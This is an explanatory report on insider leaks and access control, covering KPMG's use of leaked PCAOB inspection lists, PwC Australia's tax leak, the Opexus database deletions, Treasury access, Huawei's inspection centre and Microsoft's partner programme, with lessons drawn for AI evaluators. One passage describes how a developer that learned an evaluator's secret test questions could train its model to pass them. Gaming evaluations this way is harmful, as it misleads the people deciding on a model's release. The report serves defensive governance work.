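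Brian Sweet was an associate director at the board and had worked on the team that inspected KPMG. In April 2015, shortly before he left to become a partner at KPMG, he copied inspection files from an internal database to his office computer. On his last day he moved them to a personal hard drive, which he took with him along with some paper documents. The files included the list of KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect that year, the focus of each inspection and the criteria for choosing them.

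Sweet's new colleagues questioned him over lunch on his first day. He testified that David Middendorf, who ran KPMG's national work on audit quality, told him the next day to remember who paid him. According to trial testimony in *How Accountants Took Washington's Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme*, an article by the American watchdog group POGO, Sweet told his boss, Thomas Whittle, on his fourth day that he had taken documents. Whittle asked for the inspection list that evening. He later forwarded a copy to Middendorf, writing "Obviously, very sensitive. We will not be broadcasting this."

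Sweet also pressed KPMG to hire his friend Cynthia Holder, who still led inspections at the board. Before she joined in August 2015, she sent him a confidential document and told him that the board had cancelled one of its KPMG inspections.

The later lists came from Jeffrey Wada, an inspections leader who stayed at the board. In March 2016 he learned that he had missed a promotion, and later that month he phoned Holder and read her the names of 13 KPMG clients. He gave her two more lists in early 2017. The Accountant, a trade publication, reported that Wada called the information a "grocery list" and gave Holder his CV so that she could help him get a job at KPMG.

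| List | How KPMG got it | Could KPMG still edit the audit files? | What KPMG did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | Sweet brought it with him | For only two of the audits | Coached partners before inspectors arrived, but apparently changed no files |
| March 2016 | Wada read it to Holder | Yes | Reviewed and revised files for seven banks |
| January and February 2017 | Wada gave it to Holder | Yes, the audits were still under way | Warned some partners and assigned extra staff to two audits, but someone reported the leak before the files changed |

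Auditing standards gave a firm 45 days after publishing its opinion to assemble the final audit file, which KPMG then locked. The 2016 list arrived within that period. A KPMG partner hid the purpose of the review by telling the teams on 35 bank audits that it was part of a routine monitoring programme.

The board then had no criticism of how KPMG had checked the banks' general allowances for bad loans, an area where it had often found fault. The board thought two of the audits were so good that it wanted to learn why. Whittle worried that if KPMG could not get the next year's list, the faults would return and the firm would struggle to explain them.

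After the leak came out, the board inspected ten other banks that KPMG audited and found faults in the loan-loss work at six. If every bank audit had a 60% chance of such a fault, the chance of all seven banks with revised files passing would be 0.4^7, or about one in 600. This comparison is rough because the ten replacements may have differed from the original seven, but it suggests that the leak produced the good results.

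KPMG also used the board's secrets in other ways. It had hired a consultant to predict which audits the board would inspect, and Sweet described the board's selection criteria to the consultant. Sweet also passed the board's criticisms of another firm's audit of a Spanish bank to a KPMG partner who was bidding for a different Spanish bank's business.

In February 2017 Sweet warned a partner that the board would inspect one of her audits. The partner suspected that KPMG had confidential information and told her supervisor. The matter reached the firm's lawyers, and KPMG reported it to the board about 22 months after Sweet copied the files.

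### The penalty and the convictions that disappeared

In June 2019 the SEC censured KPMG and ordered it to pay $50 million. The penalty also covered a separate scandal in which KPMG auditors shared answers to internal training exams. Some had lowered the pass mark by editing a number in the exam's web address, and passed with under 25% of the answers correct. KPMG had to give its auditors at least 12 hours of ethics training a year and hire an independent consultant to review its ethics controls. It now locks electronic audit files within two business days.

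Prosecutors charged six people with fraud. Sweet, Holder, Whittle and another KPMG partner, David Britt, pleaded guilty. A jury convicted Middendorf and Wada in March 2019, and the judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day and Wada to nine months, according to *2nd Circ Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex KPMG Exec*, an article on the website of Latham & Watkins, a law firm that represented Wada. Holder served eight months.

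None of the six convictions stands today. In 2022 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in another case that advance knowledge of a regulator's plans is not "property" under the federal wire fraud law. The government then conceded that its trial evidence had not shown the inspection lists to be property, according to the law firm King & Spalding. In December 2023 the court sent the cases of Middendorf and Wada back for dismissal. A judge threw out Holder's convictions in March 2024, and those of the other three who had pleaded guilty no longer stand either (Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024)). The courts ruled on what the law counts as property and did not dispute that the lists had been passed to KPMG. KPMG's penalty was based on professional integrity rules instead.

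Under this distinction, a government AI tester who told a developer which tests were coming might be hard to prosecute for wire fraud, though other laws on official secrets could apply. A developer's own secrets are more clearly protected. Peter Williams, who sold Trenchant's hacking tools, pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets.

### The tax plans at PwC Australia

The Australian branch of PwC, another of the four largest firms, profited from a government's secrets without anyone changing employer. Peter Collins, its head of international tax, advised the Treasury on new rules to stop multinational companies shifting profits out of Australia. He signed a confidentiality agreement in December 2013 but shared what he learned with PwC colleagues in Australia and overseas. They used it to find clients who wanted to avoid the rules, which took effect in January 2016.

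*PwC* (2023), a report by the Australian Senate's Finance and Public Administration References Committee, reported that A$180 million a year in tax was at risk and that PwC's first fees from the scheme were at least A$2.5 million. Sixty-three people at PwC had received at least one email containing the confidential information, though PwC said most of them might have done nothing wrong.

The Australian Taxation Office noticed in April 2016 that companies were working around the new law. It demanded documents, but PwC withheld thousands, claiming they were confidential legal advice. By the end of 2017 the tax office had hints that Collins had broken his promise, but secrecy laws prevented it from giving the Treasury the details. In February 2018 Collins signed his third confidentiality agreement with the Treasury.

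The tax office did not refer him to the Tax Practitioners Board, which licenses tax advisers, until July 2020. In January 2023, nine years after his first agreement, the board announced that it had struck him off for at least two years (Tax Practitioners Board, 2023). In May 2023 a Senate committee published 144 pages of PwC's internal emails. PwC's chief executive, Tom Seymour, resigned within a week, and the firm put nine partners on leave.

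The later sanctions fell on individuals and on the firm:

- PwC had to train staff on conflicts of interest, keep a register of its confidentiality agreements and report on its progress every six months.
- The professional body for chartered accountants censured PwC and fined it almost A$100,000, AAP reported. It also suspended Seymour for four years and fined him A$15,000, according to Smith, in *Former PwC boss suspended, fined by accountants’ peak body*.
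- In September 2025 the tax board barred Seymour from practising as a tax agent for four years.
- Federal police opened an investigation in 2023 that was still running in early 2026, according to the Department of Finance's *PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) Australia* (2026).

The biggest cost to PwC was lost government work. In January 2023 it had 188 federal contracts worth A$506.7 million, according to the Department of Finance's *Examination of the ethical soundness of PricewaterhouseCoopers Australia* (2025). As departments cut ties, PwC agreed to sell its government consulting business, the source of a fifth of its revenue, to a private equity group for A$1, Jackson reported for Reuters. The sale closed in November 2023, and PwC promised not to compete for most government work for five years. It also stopped bidding for new federal contracts from April 2024 to July 2025. The Department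 of Finance then concluded that agencies could treat PwC like any other supplier, but it will monitor the firm until June 2027.

The A$2.5 million in fees was about half a percent of the value of those contracts, so the leak was a bad deal for PwC. But the partners who won the new clients did not themselves stand to lose the government's business, and for years nobody outside the firm knew about the leak.

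The confidentiality agreements did little to deter anyone. Tax Practitioners Board (2025) found that sharing such "intelligence" was widespread in Seymour's division, even though PwC's partners kept reminding each other by email that it was confidential. The agreements did help the authorities punish Collins once they had the evidence.

### What evaluators could carry between AI developers

AI evaluation has few experts, and many of them have moved between AI developers, outside evaluators and government. Paul Christiano, for example, researched alignment at OpenAI and founded the non-profit whose evaluation team became METR. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US government institute that is now CAISI. Nobody has suggested that he misused anything, and the government gained knowledge that it could hardly have found elsewhere. The PCAOB also needed inspectors who understood auditing,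 and most people who did had worked for audit firms or might want to.

The closest equivalent to the inspection list is an evaluator's private test questions and the scores that would cause concern. A developer that learned them could train its model to pass, much as KPMG improved the files that inspectors were about to read. A board or regulator deciding whether to release the model would then be relying on results that show little about how it behaves outside the test.

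Sweet's new colleagues at KPMG asked him about the regulator's inspections less than a day after he joined. A researcher who left METR or CAISI for an AI developer might likewise know about weaknesses at the developer's rivals, and the new employer would have a reason to ask.

Accenture, a large consulting firm, will see Anthropic's secrets while selling advice to other organisations that might want them, as PwC did at the Treasury. Nobody has accused Accenture of misusing anything, but Anthropic's protection depends partly on what Accenture's other teams can find out.

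Weights are harder to pass on this way, because a rival that hired the evaluator would have to keep a very large file whose origin it could not explain.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The KPMG case is good evidence for locking whatever is being inspected before anyone can learn the test. KPMG had secret lists in both 2015 and 2016, but it revised files only in 2016, when the files were still open. An AI developer could likewise give the evaluator a digital fingerprint of the model before the evaluator chooses its tests, so that the evaluator could detect a substitute. The developer could still train its next model on leaked questions, so the evaluator would also need new ones. The board's ten replacement inspections show how useful new tests can be after a leak.

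Separating teams has a worse record when it relies on people's restraint. In June 2026 the chairman of KPMG Australia told a parliamentary hearing that confidential information about the telecoms company Optus had passed "through an ethical divider" to colleagues bidding to audit its rival Telstra, according to Claims Journal's *PMG Australia Scandal Widens After It Confirms Optus Data Was Also Misused* (2026). Deloitte won the audit. A whistleblower also alleges that KPMG used confidential board papers from the property company Lendlease to bid for other audits. Australia's corporate regulator is investigating three partners, according to The Straits Times' *Lendlease to change auditor as regulator probes KPMG Australia* (2026).

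Technical barriers, such as METR's separation of projects, are stronger because a curious colleague cannot get a file just by asking for it. They still fail if somebody puts the file in the wrong place, as happened at METR.

Selling the conflicted business goes further. PwC's former government consultants now work for a firm that specialises in government clients, so they have less reason to pass secrets to tax advisers. Three years on, the sale looks sensible, but nobody has shown that it reduced leaks. An evaluator could get the same benefit by refusing all other paid work from developers.

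These cases are weak evidence for cooling-off periods, which make people wait before joining a company they have overseen. A one-year wait would have made Sweet's 2015 list useless by the time he arrived, but the selection criteria might still have been valid. It would not have stopped Wada, who was still at the board when he leaked the lists that did the most damage, though he would have had no friend inside KPMG to call until later. It would not have affected Collins either, because he never changed jobs.

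Regulators use such waits anyway. The SEC barred KPMG's independent consultant from any other professional relationship with the firm for two years after the review ended. But its order did not limit KPMG's further hiring from the PCAOB.

A permanent ban on moving to a client would remove the hope of a job there, which may have influenced Wada. It could also drive good people away from evaluation, since developers are the main employers of people with these skills. A developer could more easily keep a recruit from an evaluator away from that evaluator's tests and from decisions about any rival the recruit has examined. This depends on the same restraint that failed at KPMG Australia, so someone outside the recruit's team would have to check that the recruit is kept away.

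People who report what they see have done more to expose leaks than any of these rules, but only where somebody acts on the report. The KPMG partner's suspicion ended the American scheme within weeks. The Senate committee found no evidence that any colleague at PwC had objected in all those years. KPMG Australia took a year to tell Lendlease about the whistleblower's claims, and it dismissed the allegation about Optus as unsubstantiated before confirming it. Lendlease has since dropped KPMG as its auditor, and the state of Victoria barred the firm from new government contracts in July, according to Pavithran (2026) in *How a confidential data scandal pushed KPMG into a government contract crisis*.

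Since May 2023 Australian government contracts have required suppliers to report significant events. A developer could put a similar clause in its contract with an evaluator, with a deadline in days, and require the evaluator to report suspicions before finishing its own inquiry. The clause should also let the evaluator warn other developers and the government, because the tax office had reason to worry about Collins in 2017 but could not tell the department that was still sharing secrets with him.

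## Access left open when officials and contractors come and go

People who change jobs take knowledge with them, as Brian Sweet did when he moved from the audit regulator to KPMG. They may also keep things that somebody should have taken back, such as a working login, a laptop or a box of papers. Several departments usually share the work of offboarding, and each can assume that another has done it. Newcomers may also get access before anyone has checked who they are or how much they need to see.

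### Thefts in the last weeks of a job

The CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon University collects cases of insider crime from American court records and news reports. It counts contractors and business partners as insiders, as well as employees. *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* (Moore, McIntire and colleagues, 2013) covers 48 cases in which an insider stole confidential information. More than half of these insiders took at least some of it within 30 days of leaving.

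The researchers then tried to work out how far back an employer should read a leaver's computer records. They started with 93 thefts and kept the 26 in which the insider stole something before leaving, the employer found out afterwards, and the dates were exact. For each case they measured the gap between the last known theft and the departure. They fitted a simple model to the gaps. Counting back from the leaving date, each day has the same chance, about 2%, of being the day of the last theft, provided that no later day was. The share of last thefts that fall within the final d days is then:

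1 − (1 − 0.0205)^d

Reading back three weeks would catch about 35% of thieves, 60 days about 71%, and 130 days about 93%, so reading back more than 130 days would catch few more. The 60-day figure is in line with the 70% that Moore and colleagues got from a simulation.

The model fits the data poorly. If it were right, a mismatch this large would turn up less than 2% of the time. The cases are also few, and all of them went to American courts. A bigger problem is that the researchers left out anyone whose employer caught them while they still worked there, so the figures can't show that people steal more when they are leaving than at other times. Snowden copied files for ten months and Martin took files home for about twenty years, so a 60-day review would have covered only the end of either theft.

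Nobody had tried the method in a real organisation when the paper came out, and the researchers expected it to work less well for people who are fired. But it suits an outside evaluator, whose contract usually has an end date that the developer knows in advance. All 26 thefts left traces in computer records. To use such traces, a developer has to keep its logs for at least two months and have the evaluator's consent to read them.

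### Opexus and the account that stayed open

Opexus, a company in Washington, sells software that more than 45 federal agencies use to handle audits, investigations and requests for public records. It also stores some of their data. On 18 February 2025 it fired two engineers, the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, in an online meeting. Within an hour, Muneeb had deleted about 96 government databases.

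Both brothers had been to prison for hacking. In 2015 they pleaded guilty to crimes they committed while working as government contractors. Muneeb had stolen thousands of customers' card numbers from a cosmetics company, according to Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025), a reprinted Bloomberg investigation. Sohaib, who worked at the State Department, had taken passport and visa records, including those of an agent investigating him. A judge sentenced Muneeb to 39 months and Sohaib to 24 months.

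Opexus hired Muneeb in October 2023 and Sohaib in March 2024. According to CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*, the company says it ran a seven-year background check on each. The checks probably missed the twins' guilty pleas because the pleas were more than eight years old by then, though an internet search on either name would have found the story. Opexus has since extended its checks to ten years. A ten-year check would have found the pleas when the twins were hired, but not in late 2025.

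Opexus asked Sohaib to work with the inspector general of a customer, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. The FDIC required its own background check, and its officials discovered the convictions and warned Opexus's head of security. Sohaib told Bloomberg that Opexus had hired him on the understanding that his security clearances would come through, and that it moved him from task to task when they did not.

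The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives the times of what followed:

| 18 February 2025 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| About 4:50 p.m. | Opexus fires the brothers and disables Sohaib's Windows account and remote connection |
| 4:55 | Sohaib tries to log in and fails. Muneeb gets in and tells his brother that he is still connected |
| 4:56 | Muneeb locks other users out of an agency's database, then deletes it |
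| 4:58 | He deletes a Homeland Security database |
| 4:59 | He asks an AI tool how to clear the system logs after deleting databases |
| 5:14 | Sohaib says "They're gonna probably raid this place" |
| 5:52 | The deletions end |
| 6:22 to 6:28 | Muneeb copies about 1,805 files belonging to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) from his work laptop to a USB drive |

Three days later an accomplice wiped both brothers' work laptops by reinstalling the operating system. Muneeb then drove to Texas with a government identity card.

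Opexus cut off the twin whose record had come to light, and his login failed. But the company's report found that both twins had kept administrative access while it was offboarding them, according to Claims Journal. Opexus admitted to CyberScoop that it had handled the dismissals badly, but did not explain why it had closed one account and missed the other. In February 2026 Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate HELP Committee, asked the company to explain this in a letter (Senate HELP Committee, 2026). He also asked what safeguards it had against deletion or copying. That question is just as important, because one engineer's account should not have been able to delete 96 databases without a second person's approval.

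The brothers had also misused their access before they were fired. On 1 February, Muneeb asked Sohaib for the password of a person who had filed a complaint with the EEOC. Sohaib looked it up in the database, and someone then used it to open that person's email, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion*. The indictment accuses Muneeb of copying about 5,400 usernames and passwords from the company's network and stealing copies of at least 100 confidential tax agency reports on weaknesses in how other agencies protect tax data.

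Opexus at first told agencies that it had no evidence that the brothers had taken sensitive customer information, but Mandiant, which also investigated the OCC break-in, found that Muneeb's account had copied the 1,805 files to the USB drive. Mandiant counted just over 30 deleted databases, about a third of the number in the indictment. Some data was permanently lost, and several agencies told people who had filed records requests over four days in February that the requests had disappeared.

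Muneeb pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud. Sohaib signed a plea agreement the same day, then backed out when the judge asked whether his plea was voluntary, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026). The judge let prosecutors show the jury the statement of facts Sohaib had signed. On 7 May the jury convicted him of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of firearms, for which he faces up to 21 years in prison. The next sentencing hearing is on 16 December, according to the Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter* (2026).

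In the 56 minutes Muneeb spent deleting data, he could have copied only about 42 gigabytes over a 100-megabit-per-second home connection, or 2% of a two-terabyte frontier model. But deleting a file takes seconds whatever its size, and documents can be copied quickly. A developer that left a dismissed embedded evaluator's access open in the same way would be more likely to lose test results and security reports than weights, unless the evaluator had started copying the weights weeks earlier.

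### Newcomers at the Treasury

In early 2025 the US Treasury ran into trouble by opening accounts in a hurry, whereas Opexus had been too slow to close one. In late January the new administration sent a small team from the Department of Government Efficiency to the Bureau of the Fiscal Service, which makes most of the federal government's payments, worth more than $5 trillion a year. President Trump had set up the effort on his first day back in office to cut spending and modernise government computers. Nineteen states sued to stop the arrangement, so officials had to describe it under oath.

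Joseph Gioeli, a deputy commissioner at the bureau, told the court that his staff had planned precautions for a 25-year-old engineer on the team. The engineer worked on a bureau laptop that blocked portable drives and cloud storage, and he was supposed to have read-only access to the payment systems. On 6 February staff discovered that, the day before, they had mistakenly given him permission to alter one payment database. Gioeli said that the engineer had logged in to it only under supervision, had apparently not known about the extra permission and had changed nothing. The engineer resigned on 6 February for unrelated reasons and returned his laptop.

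In March the bureau's security chief told the court that an examination of the engineer's work had found he had emailed a spreadsheet of names and payment details to two officials at another agency, without encrypting it or getting the approval the bureau's rules required. The bureau rated the risk as low because the names had no social security numbers or birth dates beside them.

The government argued that the team members were Treasury employees carrying out the president's orders, and that they needed access to find improper payments and update old systems. The states feared that their residents' bank details and their own financial data would be exposed, and said the Treasury had given the team access without proper vetting or training. On 21 February Judge Jeannette Vargas barred the team from the systems while the case went on. She found that the Treasury could have given the team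 access carefully but, on the evidence before her, had not. She eased the ban that spring, after the Treasury documented more vetting and training.

Both sides' accounts are consistent with the sworn facts. Nobody has shown that the engineer altered a payment, and the laptop controls mostly worked. The mistakes were one wrongly set permission and an email that nothing blocked, and haste makes both more likely. A government tester who arrives at an AI developer with a 30-day deadline would put whoever sets up the account under similar pressure to rush.

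In July 2025, while working elsewhere in government, the same engineer accidentally published a private key to the AI company xAI's systems on the code-sharing site GitHub, the security journalist Brian Krebs reported. The key gave access to more than four dozen of xAI's models, and it still worked after the file was removed.

Officials also take papers with them when they leave. The special counsel Robert Hur reported evidence in 2024 that Joe Biden wilfully kept classified material after his vice presidency, but not enough to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Another special counsel, Jack Smith, charged Donald Trump with illegally keeping national defence documents after his first presidency. Trump pleaded not guilty, and a judge dismissed the case in 2024 because she found Smith's appointment unlawful.

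### Closing access in the right order

A developer could prevent most of these failures with a fixed routine for every departure:

1. Before notice, the developer needs a single list of the person's accounts, keys, devices and passes. Once it knows that someone is leaving, it reads that person's logs for the previous 60 days. At Opexus a list would have made the second twin's account harder to overlook, and the logs might have revealed the password lookup 17 days before the firing.
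2. At the moment of notice, staff close every account on the list, cut any open connections, lock the laptop remotely and test that a login fails. This would have stopped both the deletions and the copying to the USB drive. Disabling an account does not always end a session that is already running, so the second action matters as much as the first. A person who is leaving on good terms can keep email for a few weeks but should lose access to weights, unreleased models and security findings.
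3. On the same day, the developer collects laptops, papers and passes, and changes any password that the person shared with others. Opexus would then have had two intact laptops to examine, and Muneeb would not have had a government card to take to Texas. The Treasury did get its engineer's laptop back on the day he resigned. A check of boxes at the door would have caught classified papers on their way to a private house.
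4. Within 30 days, someone examines the returned devices and the person's outgoing email, looks for attempts to use the closed accounts, and replaces any keys the person held. The Treasury found the spreadsheet by an examination of this kind. That was too late to stop the email, but in time to ask the recipients to delete it. Replacing keys would also have made the leaked xAI key useless.
5. At the next audit, a person who had no part in the offboarding compares every live account with a current list of people, and closes any account that nobody will answer for. This might have exposed the service account that the OCC's intruder used. It would also have given the NSA the count of privileged users that it could not produce in 2013.

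Closing accounts before telling the person matters most when the developer is firing them. An evaluator who leaves on good terms at the end of a contract can return a laptop that afternoon, but Muneeb began deleting data six minutes after being fired. The safest time to close the accounts is just before the dismissal meeting, so personnel and security staff have to agree on the exact time.

A developer that reads two months of an evaluator's logs learns what the evaluator was looking into, perhaps before the evaluator has published a critical report. A developer could also end someone's access early and call it routine security. One remedy is to have a security team that has no contact with the staff under evaluation read the logs, and to give the evaluator's employer a written reason for every early closure.

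### When the person leaving works for somebody else

All five steps depend on knowing that someone is leaving. A company knows when its own employees leave because it stops paying them. An evaluator, auditor or official is on another organisation's payroll, and may resign, change projects or lose a clearance without anyone telling the developer. Their account then stays active and looks the same as that of a colleague who is still on the job.

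The agencies that used Opexus had no say in how it dismissed its engineers, although the company's databases held the agencies' records. Dozens of federal employees learned of the firing from Sohaib, who emailed them that day to warn that Opexus let uncleared people work on their data and that everyone used the same username and password for the databases. The FBI looked into his claims. If he was right about the password, closing personal accounts would not have kept out a former engineer who remembered it and could still reach the network.

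As a rough illustration, suppose an audit firm has 20 people with accounts at a developer, and three of them leave each year at random times. If the developer checks the list once a year, each leaver's account stays open for six months on average, so at any moment about 1.5 accounts belong to people who have left. If every account instead expires after 30 days unless somebody renews it, the average falls to 15 days and the number of stale accounts to about 0.12.

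Automatic expiry is the best protection because it ends access even if everyone forgets to. To keep an account open, someone at the firm must confirm each month that a colleague still needs it, and a busy manager may confirm the whole list without reading it. The developer can ask for a second confirmation from one of its own employees who works with the evaluator. The contract can also require the firm to report a departure within a day, or within an hour for a dismissal.

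Developers could also let evaluators log in through their own employer's system. When METR, for example, closed a departing employee's main account, that person would lose access to the developer's systems too. The developer would give up some control, since a thief who broke into the employer's login system could use it to enter the developer's.

Access is harder to control for government testers than for audit firms. A developer can refuse an audit firm that won't supply a current list of names, but it may not feel free to refuse an agency, and some agencies will not say who works for them. The published American and British testing terms don't cover departures. A change of administration can replace many officials within weeks, when an agency is least able to keep its lists in order. A developer that hosts the tests on its own servers can set every official's account to expire after 30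 days without the agency's permission. If the model runs on the agency's computers, only the agency can make the accounts expire.

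## Inspection on site and files sent out, at Huawei and Microsoft

Departing outsiders have less to give back if they never took the secret home. Britain and the Chinese telecoms company Huawei set up an inspection centre for this reason in 2010. Inspectors read Huawei's source code in a guarded building and left it there. Since 2008, Microsoft has instead sent security firms details of flaws in its software before the public hears of them. Nobody has publicly reported a leak of code from Huawei's centre. Microsoft has traced one leak to one of these firms and investigated a possible second.

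### Huawei employees with British clearances

Huawei became prominent in Britain in 2004, when it won part of a major upgrade of BT's network. As more operators bought its equipment, officials wanted to know whether it contained weaknesses that someone could use to spy on or disrupt British networks. Under an agreement with the government, the company opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Staff there search the code and hardware for vulnerabilities, partly by testing them in replicas of the operators' networks.

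Huawei owned, ran and paid for the centre, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015* (2015). The inspectors were Huawei employees, but GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, sponsored their security clearances. Inspectors needed Developed Vetting, the level that members of the intelligence services must hold. Vetting typically took six months, and recruits worked under escort until it was finished. The centre's managing director in 2015 had spent 40 years at GCHQ before joining Huawei.

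In 2013 the UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee questioned whether evaluators on Huawei's payroll could be independent enough, and recommended that GCHQ employ them instead. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), a review by the National Security Adviser, rejected the idea for practical reasons. Huawei had non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have complicated access for anyone it did not employ. The review also cited the risk that taxpayers could become liable for losses if GCHQ placed itself between Huawei and the British market.

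GCHQ could already veto appointments through vetting. The review also gave it the lead in choosing senior staff, and created an oversight board to check the centre's work and independence every year. A GCHQ executive chaired the board, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government, the telephone companies, Huawei and the centre.

An AI developer that hosts embedded evaluators, who are not its employees, has to make sure that any confidentiality agreements with its suppliers permit the evaluators' access.

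### What stayed in the building

The centre moved to larger premises in 2018. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019*, British security teams judged the building secure enough, and Huawei's head office approved it to hold all the company's source code. So the code left China, but only for a building that belonged to Huawei. During the COVID-19 lockdowns of 2020, staff could not do their core work at home. The board's *Annual Report 2021* says they developed tools and did research when they were not in the building.

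The findings had to leave the centre because the operators and the government needed them to manage the risk, and Huawei's engineers in China needed them to make repairs. In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to the operators. The HCSEC Oversight Board warned that an attacker who knew of such flaws and could reach the equipment might read customers' traffic or stop parts of a network from working. The centre's reports were probably the papers that could do the most immediate harm, and its job was to send them to organisations whose security it did not control. An AI auditor's list of broken safeguards would pose the same problem, even if the auditor compiled it in a secure room.

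### What the inspectors found

In 2015 the HCSEC Oversight Board told the government that the centre had given enough assurance about the risks from Huawei's equipment. The board's *Annual Report 2018* lowered this to "limited" assurance, and the board had not raised it by the following year.

The 2019 report shows how much an inspector can learn from source code. One version of the software for Huawei's 4G base stations contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions. A later version had only six copies but still seemed vulnerable to ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006. In places, programmers had redefined a safe function so that it ran an unsafe one, which would mislead anyone checking the code quickly. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that dealt with Huawei, attributed the faults to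 poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused them.

The inspectors also could not be sure that the code they read was the code running in British networks. A process called a build turns the source code that engineers write into the binary, the program that the equipment runs. Huawei's builds were so disorderly that the centre could not routinely rebuild the same product from the same source. By the end of 2020, ten years after the centre opened, Huawei had supplied eight product builds that the NCSC could link to the source code, and had promised to do the same for all the network products it sold in Britain.

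The centre also could not compel Huawei to improve. It described many of these problems in a 2016 report, but Huawei rejected the findings. Further work showed that the problems existed across the company's product lines. In 2020 the inspectors still saw no overall improvement in software quality, although Huawei had repaired every vulnerability they reported.

American sanctions on Huawei also reduced the centre's output. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a separate company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, because that company was not on the American sanctions list. The NCSC feared that tighter American rules would make some new Huawei products impossible to assess properly. The British government decided to remove Huawei's equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027, a deadline set out in the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued*.

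### Why a clean record proves little

The 2021 report mentions no leak from Banbury. Some precautions clearly worked. In 2018 a recruit who had passed the first checks failed full vetting, and the centre removed the recruit, who had worked under supervision throughout. In 2020 auditors found three employees without clearance, one of whom still lacked it after more than a year, but the board said none had seen sensitive data.

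However, Ernst & Young's annual audit checked whether Huawei's head office was interfering with the centre, not whether there had been leaks. The board had agreed that the auditors would not assess access to the building or its computers. Neither Huawei nor the government had much reason to publicise a theft. A foreign intelligence service that stole the code to search it for flaws would also have kept quiet, since the flaws would be useful only until Huawei repaired them.

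Even a truly clean record couldn't show that these inspectors were safer than the imaginary evaluators in the earlier calculations, because so few people worked at the centre. Suppose 40 people had worked there for ten years, which is probably an overestimate. If each had the first section's invented 0.5% yearly chance of compromise, the chance of no compromise in all that time would be 0.995^400, or about 13%. At 0.75% it would be about 5%.

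There has been less public information since 2021. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* cited a report in the *Telegraph* that Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, had shelved the next annual report, though work at Banbury continued. In June 2024 the government said that "stronger departmental governance arrangements" had replaced the oversight committee, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. The centre's holding company was still filing routine papers in December 2025, according to CorpSignals' *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited*. The filings show that the company exists, but not that anyone is still inspecting code.

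### The leak from Microsoft's programme in 2012

When Microsoft repairs a flaw, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find it, then attack computers that do not yet have the repair. To give defenders a head start, the Microsoft Active Protections Program sends approved security firms details of flaws before the monthly repairs come out. This lets the firms' products block attacks as soon as customers need protection, according to SC Magazine's *Chinese firewall maker booted from Microsoft sharing program*. The firms receive the information under a non-disclosure agreement and keep it on their own computers.

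On a Tuesday in March 2012, Microsoft fixed a serious Windows flaw. By Thursday, code that used the flaw to crash computers was public. Microsoft said in *Proof-of-Concept Code Available for MS12-020* (2012) that details in the code appeared to match information it had given its partners. The code had turned up on a Chinese-language forum, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Firm From Vulnerability-Sharing Group*. Microsoft said it knew of no public code that would let an attacker take over a computer.

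Seven weeks later, Microsoft's *MAPP Update* (2012) announced that Microsoft had removed Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese firewall maker, from the programme for breaking its agreement. Microsoft would not explain how it had traced the leak or exactly what the firm had done, according to Network Computing's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor After Windows Exploit Leak*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Microsoft had marked each partner's copy or found the source some other way.

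### SharePoint and the limits of 2025

The next suspicion concerned SharePoint, a document-sharing program that many organisations run on their own servers. In May 2025 a researcher demonstrated an attack on it at a hacking contest in Berlin. Microsoft began to warn some partners in late June and released patches on 8 July. By its own account, attackers were trying to exploit the flaws on 7 July. The patches were incomplete, and the attackers broke into hundreds of organisations before Microsoft issued better ones. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China and linked two of them to the Chinese state.

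That July, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether the attackers had learned of the flaws through the partner programme. Dustin Childs of the security firm Trend Micro, which ran the contest, thought a leak from a partner was the most likely explanation. But the only evidence is the timing. The attackers could have found the flaws themselves, and Microsoft did not publicly accuse any partner.

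In August Microsoft restricted the programme anyway. According to Bloomberg, it stopped sending proof-of-concept code (a working demonstration of a flaw) to firms in countries, including China, that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government. Those firms would instead get a written description when Microsoft released the patch to the public.

The new rule depends on what a government can demand of a firm, so it applies to honest firms as well as dishonest ones. This is sensible, because a partner's good intentions don't help much if the law obliges it to hand over what it knows. The rule hurts customers of the affected firms, who lose the head start even though many of them also use Microsoft's software. An AI developer choosing evaluators abroad would have to ask what their governments can demand of them, and foreign developers will ask the same about American and British evaluators.

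### The two methods compared

| | Huawei's centre | Microsoft's programme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copies made | Code held in a building that Huawei owned | One for every partner, on computers that Microsoft does not control |
| Speed | About six months to clear a recruit; 42 evaluations finished in 2018 | Many firms informed within days |
| Cost | A special building and about 39 staff | Mainly the work of vetting partners and preparing the files |
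| Quality of inspection | High, since staff could read the code, test the equipment and question engineers | Partners build defences against known flaws and are not there to inspect Microsoft's code |
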